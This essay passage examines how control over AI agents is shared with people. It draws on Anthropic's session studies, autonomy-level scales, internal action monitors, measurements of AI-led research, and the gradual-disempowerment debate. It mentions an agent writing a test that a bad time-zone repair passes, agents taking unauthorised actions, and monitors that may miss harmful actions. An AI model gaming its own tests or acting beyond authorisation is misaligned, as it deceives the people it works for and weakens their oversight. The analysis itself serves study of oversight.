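Whoever chooses the tests for the agent's work sets part of its target. The agent could subtract an hour from every message time, or it could make the program convert between time zones properly. Both repairs work in June, but with the first one, messages will go out an hour too early once the clocks go back in October. The agent may then write a test such as "the message for a 10:00 appointment on 20 June goes out at 8:00", which both repairs pass. A test dated 20 December would catch the bad repair, but the manager may never have thought about December.

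In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic measured how people share such decisions with its coding agent, Claude Code, across about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, which include what to do and what counts as done, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

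Claude therefore made roughly 30 per cent of the planning decisions, whereas the Auto-Pilot of 1958 never chose a speed. The count treats all decisions as equal, though picking the wrong repair matters far more than picking the wrong file name. It also leaves out sessions in which nobody talked to the agent as it worked. Anthropic says these are a substantial share of use, and people probably make a smaller share of the decisions in them.

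### A goal stated in words

The Auto-Pilot had to match the car's actual speed to a set speed, and the driver could check both on the dashboard. An AI agent has to interpret an instruction, choose intermediate goals and judge when it has finished. If it relies on a measurable substitute for the person's goal, such as a passing test, it can meet that measure without doing what the person wanted. It would then also fail the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

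The Auto-Pilot could move only the throttle, while an agent can do anything its tools and permissions allow, including installing software and sending messages. In 2026, some agents did things people had not authorised.

Overriding an agent is also more complicated. A driver using the Auto-Pilot got the throttle back at once by touching the brake pedal, but a manager who stops an agent midway may be left with a half-finished repair. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but a text message sent to a patient can't be taken back.

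Agents can ask questions in plain language, which is an advantage over the autopilots that Norman criticised for hiding problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 of Claude Code's stops by cause. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and to get approval in 11 per cent. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. For example, an agent that had passed its own June test would have no obvious reason to ask the clinic's manager about December.

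### Levels of autonomy for agents

Researchers have again tried to put the division of work on a scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the part the person plays:

| Level | The person's role | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The person directs every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the person can take over at any point |
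| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the person's knowledge and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the person only when it fails or reaches a risky step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything, and the person can read its logs or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. It adopts these levels and places them in a tradition that runs from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale through the SAE levels. Like an SAE level, an agent's level can change during use. The clinic's manager could work with the agent at L2 in the morning and move to L4 in the afternoon by changing a setting.

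Different scales can use the same name for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. The consultant is the AI system at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but the person at level 3 of Feng and colleagues'. *Defining AI Agents* also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues give two examples of L5, including Voyager, which plays the game *Minecraft*. The disagreement may be mostly about wording. A person can choose the goal for an L5 agent and then take no part in the work, like a passenger in a driverless taxi.

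### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work an agent does between an instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, which is close to supervisory control.

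That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who dislike the agent probably give up long before their 750th session. Some interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), but in 17 per cent of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

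Requiring people to approve every step doesn't guarantee that they check each one either. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many users read them before approving. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at L4.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests the share falls because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Rowsome, by contrast, took back the throttle from his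 Auto-Pilot on winding roads and left the easy ones to the device. Only 0.8 per cent of all the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible.

### Who directs AI research?

AI companies also use agents to help build the next generation of AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main result, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

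"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Work counts as AL4, or "leads", when AI can do most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. The AI may choose how to do nearly everything, but a person still gives it the task. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

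This is a company measuring itself. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings.

People can see little of the agents' work for themselves. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in a month with more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Anthropic's staff are therefore mostly supervising automatic monitors, and Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm fails applies to them too. The number of blocked actions also doesn't measure how many bad ones got through.

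OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, states that "people still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In support, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence, because cancelling a project takes one sentence, while writing its code takes thousands of lines. A better sign of human involvement is that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier made those judgements, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

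People may not keep their advantage in choosing what to do next. According to gentic.news, Anthropic reported in June that its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and 64 per cent in April 2026. This suggests that people can no longer count on being better at tactical decisions such as these, but it does not show that a model could set a laboratory's priorities.

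According to Tom's Hardware, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic's June report showed faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. The newest evidence partly supports him. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine press article, reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that more autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

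METR's staff had far better access than most outsiders get, but readers of their report can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). More generally, what the public knows about this automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

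### AI as normal technology

Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether people will stay in charge as they delegate more to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They argue that people should treat it as a tool they can control rather than as something like a separate species, but they don't claim that its effects will be small.

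Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that new AI methods take time to have an effect. Each method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange the whole building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, which would leave time to find and fix problems.

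Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control does not require a person to approve every step. Engineers already have other methods, such as limiting what a system can reach, auditing its work and building in fail-safes. As machines do more, they expect more human jobs to consist of specifying tasks and overseeing the results. Businesses would have reason to do this well, because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. The driverless taxi business fits that argument so far but doesn't prove it. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after the death in Tempe, while Waymo has kept expanding.

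In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own staff that describes something like this shift. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, so human attention limited how much they could do, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

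The same study gives reasons to doubt that oversight will stay thorough. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week, and that beginners fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The company was also growing and reorganising, so AI may not be the cause. But if other firms do the same, fewer people will learn the work well enough to supervise it. In Anthropic's coding data, sessions by people who seemed new to the subject reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people at intermediate level or above.

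oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Her quarrel is with an inference. She thinks they move from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies", and the second does not follow from the first. She also rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The first objection applies equally to any argument from cruise control. Drivers kept control of a machine that could only hold a speed, and that is poor evidence about a machine that makes plans.

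### Many small replacements

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept that change may come in small steps and think that is where the danger lies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
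2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, and any organisation that refuses it falls behind its competitors.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. Someone without a wage has less money to spend and less to offer a political party.

New York's lift attendants are a small example of the first three steps. Their strike in 1945 won good terms because offices could not run without them. Twenty years later, most office buildings had no attendants to go on strike. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities.

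Control might pass to software so gradually that nobody objects in time. Suppose a government department makes 1,000 decisions a week, and every three months it hands software a tenth of those that people still make. After five years, people make about 120 of them, though no single quarter's change looked important. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that those 120 may be the ones that matter, such as decisions about the department's purpose. The disagreement would then be about whether officials still understand the other 880 well enough to change them.

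*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs an argument, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and paying customers. A society in which most people had lost their incomes might not be able to sustain all of these.

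Another reply, from the history of cars, is that people can take back control when a machine annoys enough of them, as the seat-belt interlock did. The owners who complained to Congress could vote, and the government also relied on their work and taxes. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might keep their votes while the government no longer relies on their work or taxes.
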